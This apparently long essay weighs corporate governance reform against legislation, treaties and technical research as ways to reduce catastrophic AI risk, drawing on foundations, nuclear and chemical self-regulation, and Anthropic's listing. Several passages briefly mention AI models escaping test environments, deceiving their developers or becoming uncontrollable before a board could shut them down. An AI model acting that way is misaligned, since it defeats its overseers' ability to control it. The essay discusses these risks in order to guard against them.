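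Foundation ownership requirements can still loosen over time. The Carlsberg Foundation once had to own at least 51% of the brewery. In 2007, to let the brewery raise money for a large takeover, it got permission to reduce its stake to as little as 25%, provided it kept 51% of the votes. It gave up part of its financial stake and kept control, much as the OpenAI Foundation can.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes through a holding company, used its control in 2025. The company had lost more than half its market value since mid-2024, as its American competitor Eli Lilly overtook it in obesity drugs. In May, the company announced the chief executive's departure, and by autumn the Foundation also wanted a largely new board. The board preferred to add a few members and otherwise stay the same.

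On 21 October the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates, including its chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen. He had run the company until 2016 and now chaired both boards.

The Foundation had much of what OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Sørensen knew the business well enough to judge it without relying on the managers, and the Foundation had replacements ready. The staff had no reason to resign in protest, since the new board was trying to raise the company's value. A foundation that replaced a board for being too reckless with a profitable product would face much more resistance, and the Novo Nordisk case is little evidence of how that would end. Replacing the board also reduced managerial distance, because the person responsible for supervising the board now leads it.

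### Two industries that policed themselves

Competing companies can also agree to supervise one another. The nuclear and chemical industries both tried this after disasters.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the industry's fear that one more accident anywhere could close every plant.

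In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical manufacturers' association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with neighbours.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Expert teams visit each plant about every two years | Companies assessed themselves |
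| Sanctions | Other operators' chief executives see the ratings, and INPO can complain to a company's board | Hardly any for members that performed badly |
| Insurers | The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and takes ratings into account in its premiums | No comparable link |
| Regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant | Agencies enforced the general law, but not the programme's codes |

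Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated Responsible Care in 2000, using data on 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They adjusted each facility's toxic emissions for its size and industry, then compared members of the program with non-members. Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the reputation and change very little.

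They measured pollution, however. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later studied accidents and estimated that Responsible Care had reduced them by roughly two-thirds. The estimate depends on a statistical correction for which companies chose to join, so it is less certain than it sounds. The two findings are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours, so members may have followed the codes where they themselves had most to lose.

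INPO's effect is harder to isolate because every operator joined at once, leaving no one to compare them with. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the government also tightened its rules in those years. Private and public pressure worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism of the managers to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year.

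INPO and the Commission both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, though they had been inspecting the plant for years. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of inner lining to hold the pressure.

The White House accord falls between the two models. It requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked until the 2000s, but no regulator backs it. The DNA makers' consortium began much like Responsible Care, and the new federal policy, with its mock orders and the threat of lost customers, moves it closer to INPO.

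AI developers would find a full version of INPO harder to set up than nuclear operators did. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector borrowed from one would learn the other's secrets.

### A catastrophe that has never happened

Banks fail, patients die and reactors shut down often enough for researchers to compare companies. Nobody can compare AI developers by how many catastrophes they have caused. Suppose each has the same chance *p* of causing one in any year. Five developers over the four years since ChatGPT appeared make 20 company-years, and the probability of seeing no catastrophe in that time is:

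(1 − *p*)²⁰

The probability of a clean record stays above 5% until *p*, the annual risk per company, reaches about 14%. The clean record so far is therefore compatible with almost any estimate of the danger that people seriously defend. If the true risk were 0.1%, the five companies would cause a catastrophe once in 200 years on average, and a reform that halved the risk would change that to once in 400. No study of outcomes could detect that improvement in time to be useful.

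Researchers can count smaller events instead, as Hausman did with fires, but this works only if the smaller events rise and fall with the larger danger, which they don't always do. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had relied on falling rates of personal injury as evidence of safety, although slips and falls are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. An AI developer that counts how often its models produce offensive text could make the same mistake. Escapes from test environments are probably a better warning sign, because a model that seriously threatened people might first have to escape in a similar way.

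AI also changes much faster than these industries. A reactor runs for decades on one design, so an inspection every two years can find most slow problems. A frontier developer may release several generations of models between two such inspections. Companies also learn slowly, even from large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk controls any more than other banks in the following years, and they went into 2007 with weaker ones.

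The largest difference is that almost all the harm in an AI or pandemic catastrophe would fall on people who are neither owners nor customers. Bank shareholders, by contrast, lost half their money or more in 2008, and a reactor owner can lose the reactor, so both have some reason to be careful. The nursing homes and the chemical companies' emissions are therefore closer precedents than the reactors, and in both cases companies left to themselves did badly.

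Nuclear law has a partial remedy. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to more than $150 million per reactor, so each has a financial reason to care how the others behave. If five AI developers worth $1 trillion each had to contribute up to 2% of their value after an accident at any of them, the fund would hold up to $100 billion, a thousandth of the $100 trillion harm in the earlier example. That would compensate victims of a catastrophe for very little of their loss, but a developer that could lose $20 billion through a competitor's carelessness would have good reason to ask for inspections.

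## Whether this should be a priority

Premise 5 is that effort spent on corporate governance reduces risk more than the same effort spent on the alternatives, mainly legislation, international agreement and technical AI safety research. People who compare causes usually ask how much success would reduce the risk, how likely extra effort is to succeed, and how few people already work on the cause. How much corporate governance reform would reduce the risk depends largely on what competitors do.

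### What reform at one company might achieve

If one company declines a risk and a competitor takes it the next month, the public is hardly any safer. A rough estimate shows how much this replacement effect matters. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Let *s* be the company's share of the total risk, *q* the chance that reform changes its decisive choice, and *r* the fraction of the declined risk that competitors take instead. The total risk then falls by:

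*s* × *q* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the company carries 30% of the total risk, reform has a 20% chance of changing its choice, and there is a 50% chance that a rival takes the same risk instead. Reform then reduces total risk by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%. If the chance that a rival takes the risk is 90%, total risk falls by only 0.6%.

Even 3% may be too high. The Effective Institutions Project put existential risk over the century at about 8%, so a 3% reduction would be 0.24 percentage points. Its researchers expected a reduction of only 0.135 points from spending $100 million on improving the US president's office. A new charter at one company probably doesn't do more good than a better-run presidency, so at least one input is probably too high. It is most likely the 20%, because formal powers have held up badly under pressure.

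The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at their original values.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Fall in total risk | Optimistic value | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of the risk | 10% | 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that reform changes its choice | 5% | 0.75% | 40% | 6% |
| Fraction that competitors take instead | 95% | 0.3% | 20% | 4.8% |

These ranges are guesses too, but replacement makes the largest difference, a factor of 16. It can also make the reform harmful. If a less careful competitor creates 1.2 units of risk for every unit the company declines to create, total risk rises by 1.2%.

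However, a competitor can rarely release a replacement immediately. It may be six months behind, which gives others time to prepare. A board that withholds a model could also publish the test results that worried it, and a competitor that shares those worries might then stop as well. But a less careful competitor would learn from the results that the dangerous capability is within reach.

### Getting competitors to hold back together

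Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for slowing down the whole industry. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. The company's prospectus shows why it hesitates to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

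When Anthropic listed, Amodei promised in a public message that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise did not depend on competitors, but a public message binds the company much less than a charter would. Eleven days later, he announced the six-week delay to the company's next model.

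Anthropic could afford a longer delay. Only $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments are due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share offering alone raised about $79 billion. The main obstacle to a year's delay is what competitors would do in the meantime.

Coordination would reduce that obstacle. Suppose an agreement binds developers who together carry 70% of the risk, and outsiders take up 30% of whatever those developers decline. If the agreement works, total risk falls by 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. It therefore needs only about a 6% chance of success to match the 3% reduction from reforming one company.

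Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could create antitrust problems, so companies need an intermediary. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that someone would also have to check that everyone was keeping to a slowdown, and that China would have to take part. He thinks China has some reason to agree because it is behind.

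Governance reform could help here. A board could promise to pause if named competitors also paused, and give a committee the power to carry out the promise. The company would lose little if the others refused, though it should have an antitrust lawyer check the wording.

### Laws, treaties and technical research

A law can bind competitors without their consent and without raising antitrust problems. If American developers account for 70% of the risk, a law strict enough to change their decisive choices would also need about a 6% chance of success to match reforming one company. The American laws now in force are much weaker, since they mostly require companies to describe their own arrangements. A treaty that covered every developer would need only a 3% chance, because it would leave no developer to take the risks that others declined. In 2025, Ball saw no path to such a treaty.

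Technical research largely avoids the replacement effect, because total risk falls further when a competitor copies a safety method. Todd reports that the field has a growing number of concrete projects and that engineering and operations are becoming the bottleneck, which suggests it can use more people now. But research may not produce a method that works on the most capable systems, and a company still has to decide to spend the money or time needed to use one.

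| Approach | Effect if it works | Chance of success | How many people work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance reform | Changes one company's choices, minus what competitors take | Fair for new rules, lower for rules that hold when a lot of money is at stake | Very few |
| Legislation | Binds every developer in a jurisdiction | Good for disclosure, low so far for power to stop a release | More, including company lobbyists |
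| International agreement | Could bind nearly every developer | Low at present | Probably few |
| Technical research | Makes many companies' models safer | Good for small advances, unknown for the most capable systems | Probably the most |

These entries are judgements, because no study has compared the four approaches directly. The approaches also overlap. For example, an engineer who invents a way to detect a deceptive model needs someone at the company with the authority to act on the result.

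For pandemics, the alternatives include physical defences. Todd recommends monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and cleaning indoor air. He calls this work unusually tractable and says much of it is still neglected. It would help regardless of which company sold the DNA used to make a pathogen, so it compares well with reforming DNA makers' boards one at a time.

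### Who already works on it

Open Philanthropy recommended giving the Effective Institutions Project $400,000 over two years. The money was for fundraising, advice to donors, research and outreach on AI governance in general. Even if the project had spent all of it on companies' charters and boards, $200,000 a year would have paid for only one or two researchers.

Founders Pledge says the project also helped run a workshop for donors who planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy in 2024. The grant is worth at most about a thousandth of that per year. This comparison is rough because the donors may have changed their plans and some of the research may have had little to do with catastrophic risk.

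Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on the interventions he recommends, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed AI up. He doesn't say how many work on each intervention. Judging by who publishes on the subject, probably dozens of people specialise in corporate governance as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. Many more lawyers and bankers draft these companies' charters, but they usually work for the companies and their investors.

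A small field can be a good place to work even if its total effect is modest. Suppose 50 people working on one company's reform give it a 20% chance of success, and 500 people working on a strict law give it a 12% chance. With the earlier inputs, the law campaign reduces total risk by about 5.9% and the company campaign by 3%, but each person in the company campaign contributes about five times as much on average. This advantage would shrink as more people joined, because the first few can take the easiest tasks.

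### What the companies offer a reformer

Few people have to agree to change a company's rules. Four of Anthropic's seven founders control a majority of its general votes, though a charter amendment also needs the board's approval. A federal law normally needs the support of a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president.

Companies can also move faster than governments. A board could appoint an auditor at its next meeting, while California's SB 813, a law on AI auditors that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write the application rules.

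Governance work can continue when politicians are hostile to regulation or busy with other issues. Ball notes that Congress had not properly funded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties often supported the controls. A reformer who depends on Congress must get a law passed and then keep securing the money to enforce it.

Reform can also prepare companies for later laws. A company that already keeps test logs for an internal auditor can quickly show them to a government inspector. Ball thinks brief opportunities for international cooperation are most useful to a country whose domestic governance already works. Todd similarly wants people to plan a slowdown now, so that governments have something ready to adopt when political support grows.

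Rules that are easy for a company to adopt are usually easy to drop. Google, for example, dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. A reformer can make rules last by putting them in the company's charter, but that requires more people to agree.

### Ball's proposal for private regulators

Ball proposed a system between voluntary reform and ordinary regulation:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
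2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. A developer may choose a body, which then audits it every year.
3. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort, the law of civil injuries, for harm that a customer causes by misusing its model.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
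5. If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If one of a body's clients causes a disaster, the others lose their protection too, so each developer has a reason to choose a strict body.

Ball would have regulators oversee whole companies, including their internal processes and models that only their staff use. He prefers competing private bodies to a single government regulator, partly because he expects professions threatened by AI to lobby a government regulator to slow AI down.

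Developers can refuse to join, so a private body can't demand much more than the legal protection is worth to them. If a developer expects $1 billion a year in claims over misuse, it will accept standards that cost somewhat less than that. If it expects courts to reject nearly all such claims, it has little reason to join apart from the reputation that a certificate brings. Courts have not settled whether developers are liable for misuse. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

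The commission may also hesitate to use its strongest penalty. If all the leading developers chose the same private body, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

California considered something similar. As first proposed, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) drops that defence. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

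California therefore kept the private inspectors but removed most of the reward for using them. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. Governor Gavin Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the two bills, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

### Why two former directors want regulation

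Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley have unusual authority here because they sat on OpenAI's board and voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Business Insider reported that they wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation. They still defended removing Altman.

Toner explained the reasoning more fully that September in testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is or to decide how much testing is enough, and companies are under pressure to beat competitors, raise money and attract staff. Even a company that is trying to be careful has no clear standard to meet, so in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. She said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money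 is on the line".

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the same hearing that the incentive to release models quickly affects the whole industry, according to TechTarget.

The bank and nursing-home studies support Toner and McCauley's argument about incentives, so it doesn't rest only on the one crisis they went through. Nor does it depend on any avoidable mistakes their board made in that crisis. The argument is a strong reason not to rely on governance reform alone, and also a reason to lower the 20% chance in the estimate. If the chance is 5%, reforming one company reduces total risk by 0.75%.

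Governance reform could still be useful despite this argument, because the laws Toner wants would work partly through the companies' own governance. She asked Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage risk, support independent audits, protect whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for harm. An auditor's warning is more useful if it reaches directors who can stop a release.

In 2024, Toner also rejected the claim that regulation would let China take the lead, because Chinese developers were then far from overtaking American ones. But even a competitor that is behind can create a risk that another company has avoided. If the danger is misuse, a downloadable model half a year behind the leading ones may be enough.

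### Whether good governance could delay a law

Toner told the Senate that companies often call regulation premature. A company with a safety committee and an outside auditor could also argue that regulation is unnecessary, and a politician who opposes regulation could cite the White House accord to make the same argument.

According to the earlier figures, a strict law that worked would reduce total risk by 49%, and reforming one company would reduce it by 3%. The reform would therefore do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of getting that law by more than about six percentage points.

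So far, voluntary measures seem to have helped legislators more than they have hindered them. SB 53 made the safety frameworks that several companies already published a legal requirement, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen it. But SB 53 is a mild law, and companies may resist a law that lets a regulator block a release. A reformer can test a company's sincerity by asking it to support a specific bill as well as change its own rules.

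### Dangers beyond a board's reach

Roberto Tallarita objected that an AI system might become uncontrollable before directors could shut it down. If this happens within hours, no board vote will help. But directors can act months earlier, when they decide whether to start a training run, how much to spend on security, and which employees may shut a system down without asking anyone.

The risk of theft is harder to answer. Todd thinks AI companies probably can't yet secure their models against a determined foreign government, so another country might steal and use a model that a board had withheld. Better security would still reduce the number of groups able to steal the model and give defenders more time. A board would also have no control over a government's own military programme. Theft and government programmes both reduce the share of the risk that company reform can affect.

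### Founders with nobody above them

Protecting a company from its shareholders can leave its founders with too much power. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders can outvote public investors, who could buy only one of its five share classes. Todd warns that it could be extremely bad for one company to have unchecked control of advanced AI, even if the AI does what its owners want. He wants developers to design the most powerful models so they won't follow the orders of a single person, such as a chief executive.

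Lichtenberg also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a special class of shares lets the Ochs-Sulzberger family's trust choose most of the directors. This helps protect the paper's journalism from investors, and few people consider it dangerous. But a newspaper's owners can't replace their staff with obedient software. If AI developers can, their founders will no longer have to fear mass resignations, the threat of which reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023.

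Reformers should therefore not help shield founders from investors unless somebody else can overrule the founders. At Anthropic, that means a trust the founders can't overrule. An outside regulator would be safer still, because founders can't amend a statute.

### After the share offerings

Investors have the most influence over a company's charter before it lists. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so the best opportunity to influence Anthropic's charter has passed.

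But OpenAI has not listed yet, and the agreements that protect its nonprofit's control may come up for renegotiation before it does. Most companies that make synthetic DNA are also still private. Founders can still agree to changes after a company lists. A fixed charter also makes good provisions harder to remove. Legislators can change the rules at any time.

The limited time left for reform affects how urgent the work is more than how important it is. A campaign for separate boards at OpenAI should start before the offering, but research on how a board committee should judge a dangerous model will be just as useful afterwards.

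### Where lists of priorities place this work

Todd lists eleven priorities for reducing AI risk, and none of them is reforming companies' boards or charters. He looks for work that seems useful from many points of view and that few people are doing. His list starts with technical research on keeping AI systems under control, followed by independent testing, and also includes preparing for an international slowdown.

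Several of Todd's priorities need changes inside companies. He suggests that companies and governments agree on "red lines", dangerous behaviour that would trigger a planned response such as turning a model off. Somebody at the company must have the authority to turn it off, which a charter or board rule can provide. He also wants better security at AI companies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Todd warns that every intervention has drawbacks and that anyone confident of helping is wrong, so his omission of governance reform is only weak evidence against it.

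Other organisations give corporate governance reform more weight, but alongside other work. Founders Pledge recommends the Effective Institutions Project, which ranked companies among the most important institutions to improve. The project also tries to influence governments and international bodies, and has commissioned reports on institutions such as the US National Security Council. Baum and Schuett called for equal attention to corporate governance and public policy when far fewer people were watching these companies.

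Todd's ordering is reasonable for most people choosing what to work on, because a law or a technical method can affect many companies at once. But people with unusual access to a company might achieve more with a few conversations about governance than with years of work on legislation. Examples include a lawyer advising OpenAI on its listing, an early investor in a DNA start-up or a friend of one of Alphabet's founders.
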